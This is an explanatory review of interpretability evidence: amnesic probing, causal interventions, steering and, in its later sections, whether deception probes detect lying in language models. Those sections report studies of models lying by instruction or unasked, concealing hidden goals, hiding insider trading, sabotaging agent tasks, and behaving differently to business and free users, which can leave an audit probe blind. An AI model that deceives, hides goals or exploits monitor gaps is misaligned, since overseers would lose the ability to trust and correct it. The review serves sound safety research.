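In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT predicts words from the linguistic properties that probes can read in its final layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and then used a projection to set the activations' components along the classifier's directions to zero. A new classifier can often still predict the property from what remains, so they repeated both steps until a classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most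 common class. They then passed the projected activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Any large enough deletion will damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words it could see with 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
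|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so the drop is weak evidence that the model uses those relations. The evidence is much better for the coarser parts of speech, where erasure lowered performance by 32 points and the random control lowered it by fewer than 5.

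Erasing a property may also remove others that are correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the true value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too. The check can underestimate such losses, because a retrained layer can use the supplied labels in ways the original model never did. For the coarser parts of speech, for example, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which was higher than before erasure.

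Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing them didn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use them at this stage. However, when they hid the words BERT had to predict, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. The conclusion therefore depends on whether those words are hidden.

### An erased feature that the model must be using

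Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tried amnesic probing on a task where they knew what the answer depended on. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A dog barked" entails "an animal barked", but "no dog barked" doesn't entail "no animal barked". In their data set, the correct label depends on two features: how the original noun phrase is related to the one that replaces it, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of entailment.

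They erased these features from the final vector that the model's classifier reads. In one RoBERTa model, which was 79.8% accurate, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Erasing the combination of the two raised it by 0.3 points. Erasing the entailment label itself, which is the answer, lowered it by only 1.6. By the usual standard the erasures had worked, since probe accuracy fell by between 37 and 46 points. Erasing the label cost a second RoBERTa model 16.5 points and a third nothing. (In two BERT models, the probes could barely read the label to begin with.)

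The classifier's only input is this vector, so the vector must still have contained the information, and the erasure was incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues describe the classifier as linear. If so, it is itself a linear probe that still worked after the trained probes had failed. Otherwise, it detected the label in a form that linear probes can't.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vector held redundant copies of the features. The features had only two or three classes, so the procedure removed few of the vector's many directions. Removing a few random directions never affected accuracy either, which made the random control useless. An experimenter who followed the usual rule would have concluded that the model doesn't use the features that determine the answer. The finding about phrase boundaries also came from removing few directions for a two-class feature and seeing no damage,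 so it is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use those boundaries.

Their remedy, "mnestic" probing, keeps only the directions the probes found. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few directions for the label, for the combined features and for the relation between the noun phrases. For the direction of entailment, it rose hardly faster than with random directions. The steep rises show that the classifier can work from the kept directions, but not that it depends on them when it has the whole vector. Three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes fell far short, so a comparison with a single random draw is unreliable.

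Redundancy affects patching too. Suppose two features carry the same bit, and the model answers "yes" if at least one of them is 1. On one prompt both are 1, and on another both are 0. Setting one copy to 0 on the first prompt doesn't change the answer, as in the earlier majority vote. Setting either copy to 1 on the second prompt changes the answer to "yes", which suggests that each copy fully explains the answer. Patching in both directions, with the copies patched both separately and together, reveals the redundancy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

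### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can leave part of its target in place and also damage other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both errors in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They call an intervention complete if it fully transforms the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested for completeness and selectivity with separate validation probes, trained on data they had not used to design the intervention.

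Suppose an intervention is meant to erase information about whether a subject is singular or plural. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should give each option 50%. If it gives "singular" 80%, it is off by 0.3, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. (The factor of 2 makes the score 0 when the probe gives one option 100%.) If the intervention is meant to replace singular with plural, completeness is the probability the probe gives to "plural". Selectivity compares the probe's predictions about another property before and after the edit. Here that property was the number of a different noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

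Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT. These are the results for four of them in the final layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection (erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erases the smallest subspace it can) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (replaces, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (replaces, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

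After repeated projection, completeness was 0.33, which means the validation probe still assigned one of the two options a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as repeated projection, but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Making any of the methods stronger eventually reduced selectivity, and no method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

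Erasure's low score may come partly from how it is measured. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence gives a validation probe an example of an "erased" activation to learn from. Canby and colleagues regard this as a fault of erasure itself. They are right when the claim is about what the model uses, because such claims concern values that occur naturally.

AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 is still well short of 1. The grammatical numbers of the two nouns were correlated in the data used to train the interventions, and Canby and colleagues kept this correlation to make the test realistic. A researcher who can choose the training data should make the target property vary independently of the properties it usually occurs with.

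### States the model never reaches

Setting one feature to a natural value can still create an unnatural state, because that value may never occur with the rest of the layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that a wide range of common methods push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but "pernicious" if the edit produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway that ordinary prompts never activate.

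One safeguard is to check how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. The edited activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, which is within the natural range. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. But 95% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity of 0.99 could still mean an unusually large change. The study has a better argument that the edits didn't just disrupt the model. Edits at different token positions moved the activations by similar amounts, but only edits at one position had the effect, whereas general disruption would probably have produced it at other positions too.

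*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automatically flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (its distance from the average, relative to the natural spread) is above 2. It then labels the patch pernicious if its effect on the output is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a patch that works through the model's real mechanism would also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish it from a pernicious one. The distance threshold is also doubtful. Normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions typically have a distance of about √768, or 28, so without rescaling the library would flag nearly every natural activation.

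Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance checks against known answers. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway reads a direction in a later layer and activates only above a threshold. They set the threshold just above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways stay inactive on those prompts unless an intervention triggers them. An intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it gives the intended answer but the answer reverses when the pathways are switched off.

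Across 1.4 million interventions, distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded through the right mechanism. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", wrong-mechanism successes were farther from the nearest natural activation than genuine ones in only 21–46% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so they tended to be closer. Mahalanobis distance did better than chance in some models and worse in others.

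An intervention's downstream effects are more informative. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron's activation on natural prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. When a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism lost more of this preference than genuine successes did in 82–100% of pairs. The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In those cases, the figure was 39–70% in the three larger models. Restricting the neurons to natural combinations sometimes helped, but Liu and Chen consider this problem unsolved.

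Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find one that works through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a direction such that swapping its value between prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The search optimizes for that output regardless of the route that produces it. On the pronoun task, planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the method's successes.

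Nobody knows how many such pathways real models contain. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% on one task when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary patching, but much less so about directions found by an optimiser.

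### What gives a direction control over the output

A successful steering experiment shows only that a direction can change the output. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the same direction can work on one prompt and fail on another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains why by writing the effect of a small push as a product of three factors.

Let r equal 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others, and let s be the change in each token's score when the activation moves along the direction. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

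spread(s) × spread(r) × correlation(r, s)

where the spreads are standard deviations over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

The spread of s is the direction's capacity, or how strongly a push along it changes the output. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the prompt.

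A concept's responsiveness is the spread of r. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, this spread is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. It is therefore hard to steer a model towards a concept that the prompt makes very unlikely. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Steering in random directions was limited in the same way, so the limit seems to come more from the prompt than from the choice of direction.

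The correlation is the direction's alignment with the concept on that prompt. For most of the models, the direction that best promoted a concept on one prompt had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the direction that best promoted it on another. In tests of 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

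How much a direction controls the output thus depends on the prompt. Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Steering with these probes worked 17% to 118% better than with ordinary ones, depending on the model, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe reads therefore seems to lie along directions that help predict a concept but barely affect the output. The analysis covers only small pushes and concepts that show in the choice of words, so it would miss a feature that changes what a model does without changing its vocabulary.

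### When too many explanations fit

To show that a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers often look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They use the map to swap a variable's value between two runs, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then passes the test on every network that solves the task.

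The argument relies mainly on two assumptions. Different inputs must give different activations, and for every possible output, each layer must have an activation that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network output that answer, so the network doesn't have to carry out the algorithm itself.

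The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps to find out. They tried to match Pythia models to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence. Flexible maps achieved a perfect match on held-out tests even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore gives some protection against spurious matches, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. Researchers face the same dilemma in choosing how powerful a probe should be. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control, because a map that succeeds there is not evidence of anything training produced.

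Even without flexible maps, many explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also started with two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every swap test. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had only one interpretation.

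These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues don't show that the problem is as severe at scale. It also affects claims about what a feature means, or about *the* mechanism behind a behaviour, much more than claims that the model uses the feature. Two incompatible accounts of an algorithm may agree that changing a certain feature changes the output, so the claim that the model uses that feature can hold even when nobody knows which account is right. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets researchers predict and control behaviour. That is reasonable for the prompts tested, but rival explanations may lead to different predictions on other prompts, and researchers should next test the prompts where the predictions differ.

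### Statistical guarantees

A well-designed intervention still yields an estimate from a limited number of runs. If the score lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of runs needed to know its average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A sample of 738 runs guarantees a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, but only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred runs and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

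Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with 95% probability, however often the researcher checks the results. A version that exploits low variance needed 64 runs to certify that a simplified digit-recognising network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while a simpler version needed 1,141. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the distribution they originally declared. If they test many features, they need a further correction, because among 100 features with no effect, about five will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of features corrects for this.

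None of this makes up for a badly chosen test. Asiaee certified five circuits in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads, as recovering at least 90% of the model's behaviour on a task. The estimates were precise, all between 96% and 97%, but they couldn't show which circuit, if any, was the model's mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantees concern how good an estimate is, not whether the estimated quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

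### A short protocol

The following steps test whether a model uses a feature. They draw on the evidence above and on the evaluation procedure that Barez and colleagues recommend.

1. **Held-out prompts.** Name the prompts, the feature and the output measure before intervening. Find the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another that includes paraphrases and unfamiliar formats.
2. **Natural replacement values.** Take the new values from other prompts in the set, as in the shuffling procedure for causal strength. Report the size of the edit relative to the usual difference between prompts.
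3. **Matched random controls.** Repeat the edit with many random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions, and make the edits equally large. Report the whole range of results. If an optimiser chose the direction, run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.
4. **Dose response.** Increase the edit gradually from nothing to the natural difference, then beyond it. An effect that appears only beyond the natural range is evidence of control, not of use.
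5. **Coherence checks.** At each strength, check that the text remains fluent and that unrelated abilities survive. Hold later neurons within their natural ranges and see whether the effect remains.
6. **Groups before negatives.** If nothing happens, patch in the opposite direction and edit likely copies of the feature together before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

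## Do models use what deception probes detect?

A deception probe predicts from a language model's activations whether the model is lying. Developers want such probes because a model that lies well may give no sign of it in its text. Experiments show that some directions these probes find affect a model's answers. But the effect can be much simpler than lying, such as making the model more likely to say "True". Many probes also detect something that merely accompanied lies in their training data.

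### What the labels contain

Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. They can't directly observe what a model believes, so they label their training data by a proxy. One method uses true and false statements about simple facts. Another gives the model the same true statements under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest, and labels the activations by the instruction. Others use role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, or ask the model "Did you lie?" and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

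The researchers then fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, and choose a threshold that flags about 1% of ordinary answers. Small errors at this step can have large effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2%.

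Doubts about the labels go back at least to early truth probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these probes failed on simple negations, which led Marks and Tegmark to suspect that the probes had found features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether eight earlier probes have this problem. They asked three models factual questions and had each one answer both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Because the system prompt alone is enough to identify the lies in this data set, they made a second version in which the true and the false answer both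 follow the role-play prompt.

They also separated truth from obedience to instructions. One question asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe rates every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

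| What the probe's training labels compare | Different system prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Honest and deceptive replies, read at "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
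| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When truth and obedience conflict, all the earlier probes in the table tend to track obedience. They may still contain information about truth, but obedience outweighs it.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and added questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because this training data separates truth from obedience by design, so its score on the role-play prompts is better evidence. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

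### False alarms on honest text

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, looked for false alarms from two of the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. They applied the probes to text that resembles deception but isn't meant to fool anyone. In some prompts, the model was sarcastic or played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it played an actor reciting a student's false excuse for late work, or translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie.

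Both probes flagged 87–100% of the sarcastic answers, game answers and recitals. They flagged less than 36% of the translations and paraphrases, which also repeat a deceptive line, so the content of the line can't be the only trigger. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers from a 14th-century peasant who holds the false beliefs of the time, while the probe trained on instructions flagged 4%.

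Whether all of these are errors depends on what the probe is for. Gupta and colleagues label an answer in the game as honest because the user has asked for a falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues label role-played falsehoods as lies because a user could come away with a false belief. A probe that fires on both kinds of answer fails Gupta and colleagues' test but passes von Klinski and colleagues', which illustrates Harding's point about misrepresentation. Under either labeling, though, a lie detector should not switch between classifying the peasant as a liar and as honest when only the detector's training data changes.

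### The truth or the expected answer?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a case in which the training labels fit two descriptions equally well. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals on every trial tested.

A probe trained to read the secret bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer have identical training data. With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the truth, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. The low AUROC therefore doesn't by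 itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly from the same activations. However, it had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals then performed at chance up to layer 16 but perfectly by the last layers. In that version at least, the probe read something the model had computed.

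A model that always gives rivals the opposite of the true bit must use the true bit somewhere, because its answer depends on it. But it may not use the direction the probe found. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained model along that direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even with vectors longer than a typical activation.

In the model instructed to deceive, the probe that was worse at detecting the truth gave more control over the model's answers. Jayabahu steered at layer 32 and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. Depending on the strength and sign of the push, this share ranged from 16% to 93% with the direction from ally conversations, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction from both ally and rival conversations. This is probably because the ally direction partly tracks the answer the model is about to give, so pushing along it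 changes that answer. Since every trial received the same push, the experiment can't distinguish a change in how the model uses the truth from a general bias towards one answer.

### Removing what a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into parts to see which ones affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on six topics, in affirmative and negated form, and told it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe is a single direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 on these prompts.

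They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings share 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, far more than the 0.6 and 2.4 or so expected by chance. Still, most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

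They then subtracted the contributions of chosen features and let the model answer. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The flips did not make the model more honest. These are the answers to 800 statements before and after the removal of 16 shared features:

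| Answer before | "True" after | "False" after |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (710) | 624 | 86 |
| "False" (90) | 4 | 86 |

Nearly all the flipped answers changed from "True" to "False". This is partly because 89% of the answers were originally "True", but "True" answers were also more likely to flip (12% against 4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If the features had been making the model lie, removing them should have raised accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False" whether or not the statement is true.

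The comparison between shared and probe-only features is less informative than it looks, because some of the difference comes from how the researchers selected them. They chose the shared features partly because the output is sensitive to them, and they excluded such features from the probe-only group. The difference also shrank when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

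A comparison of five sets of 16 features gives a better picture. The last column is the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

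Sensitivity alone does not explain the effect of the shared features, because the features to which the output was most sensitive flipped only 5.4% of answers. For the activation-aware selection, Tiwari and colleagues looked for a small set of features that reproduces the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature is. They used no information about the model's answers, so nothing in the method favoured features that affect the output. The selected features still flipped more answers than any other set, almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%).

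This probe's direction affects what the model says, and the probe and the activations are enough to find the responsible features. Simply picking the features that align best with the probe doesn't work. Alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. But inactivity can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 16 best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features.

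The paper's title therefore doesn't describe its main case very well. The experiments give good evidence that the direction controls the answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses it, because removing features together can create states that no prompt produces. They also cover only one behaviour, saying "True", in one layer of one model. Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe that detects cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, but the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's score. Removing its features barely affected the original probe, so they drew no conclusion about what the model uses.

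### Lies with and without an instruction

In all of these experiments, researchers produced the lies by instruction, reward or role-play, but the lies that matter most in practice are those nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about it. Some prompts also included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out. Others included an incentive to mislead but no instruction, and a second model judged whether the first had misled.

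Spontaneous and instructed deception have something in common. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest answers) of 98% on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The directions for the two kinds had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. But a probe trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers failed to do so on spontaneous cases, recognising only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

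Luikham also steered the model. On prompts with only an incentive, the judge's average score for fabrication was 6 out of 100. Adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised it to 85, and adding the one from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. Subtracting the first direction turned 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the second turned 86%. Random directions did the same to 35%, which shows how easily any disturbance can interrupt a fabrication. There were few spontaneous fabrications to test, so these percentages are imprecise.

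The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception did little better than guessing (53%). Deception was easiest to detect in the answer itself. Luikham suggests that instructed deception gives stronger steering directions because it is more explicit in the activations. The direction at the end of an instructed prompt may also mostly represent the instruction. Adding it would then be much like telling the model to deceive, which would show that the direction can control the model's behavior, but not that the model enters the same state when it deceives unasked. One could test whether it does by replacing the feature's value on a prompt where the model deceives spontaneously with its value on a similar prompt where it is honest.

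### When is a false answer deceptive?

Even with a perfect record of a model's false statements, we could not tell which of them were deceptive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Its output is then deceptive, but the system did not conceal the trade in order to mislead anyone.

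Shkolnikov describes four mistaken inferences from such outputs and tests each on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One is to assume that a later report reveals an earlier decision. The prompt listed ten options and told the models to choose one secretly and reply "DONE". When asked afterwards what they had chosen, they gave answers spread over all ten. Every run had the same text, and therefore the same activations, up to that question, so no particular choice could have existed in one run and not in another. A changed answer therefore can't be a lie about an earlier choice. When the prompt assigned a secret choice, the models reported it with about 99.9% probability.

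A model may also give an answer it did not prefer. Shkolnikov asked models yes-or-no questions about a log and measured their preferences before sampling an answer. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had preferred the true answer. This matters for probes because researchers who label pre-answer activations by the sampled answer can give identical activations opposite labels.

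A model may also prefer a false answer for reasons other than misleading someone. To separate these cases, Shkolnikov varied what the recipient knew. The model played a trading system reporting to a manager, Amy, who in one version already knew that the trade relied on inside information and in the other did not. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the source was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. These differences depended heavily on the question's wording, and were 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

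This is evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects what these models say. It also suggests a test for probes, since a feature that represents deceiving should change with what the listener knows, even if the answer stays the same. In "Wrong Answers Only", the listener knows the answers are false, yet both probes that Gupta and colleagues tested fired. That fits a feature for falsehood or playfulness better than one for deceiving.

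The last mistake concerns where a deceptive strategy comes from. A model can use a feature to deceive whether the strategy came from its prompt, its training or anywhere else. Giving the models a motive to conceal the source raised their preference for concealment much less than also telling them how to do it, which added a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself. That may be so, but saying that a model uses a feature to deceive doesn't require such an objective.

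### Monitoring without use

A monitor can detect deception from features that the model doesn't use, and even from features of a different model. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. The features it read were in GLM-4.7-Flash, so they can't have caused the Gemini agents' falsifications.

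A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, however. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, this probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even a low false alarm rate matters because serious deception is presumably rare. If one action in 1,000 is sabotage, and a monitor catches 90% of sabotage and flags 1% of innocent actions, only about 8% of its alarms will be real. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick review, but not if it shuts the system down.

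The strongest evidence for probes as monitors comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Half of the transcripts contain a statement the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They then monitored agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

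On SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text had 0.977. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage began was at least 25 percentage points higher than a text monitor's. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since the text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, which can leave traces in the activations. But a probe that detected only the hidden instruction would not have done this well, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent.

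Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which the lie can't be detected from the text. They used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and compared false denials of that goal with true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both methods.

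One of the eight models promotes a fictional company to business customers but behaves normally towards users of a free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor's probe may therefore find nothing if the relevant persona isn't active during the audit.

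Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it has no hidden goal. Detecting a correlate of lying is enough for the weak hope, and their results support only that one. They tested detectors on prompted lies and on 13 models trained to conceal something, after checking the models' written reasoning for signs that they believed what they were denying. The median balanced accuracy of a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that did not suit the new cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose eight models included seven of these, got better results, which suggests that more varied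 training data and more flexible probes can help considerably.

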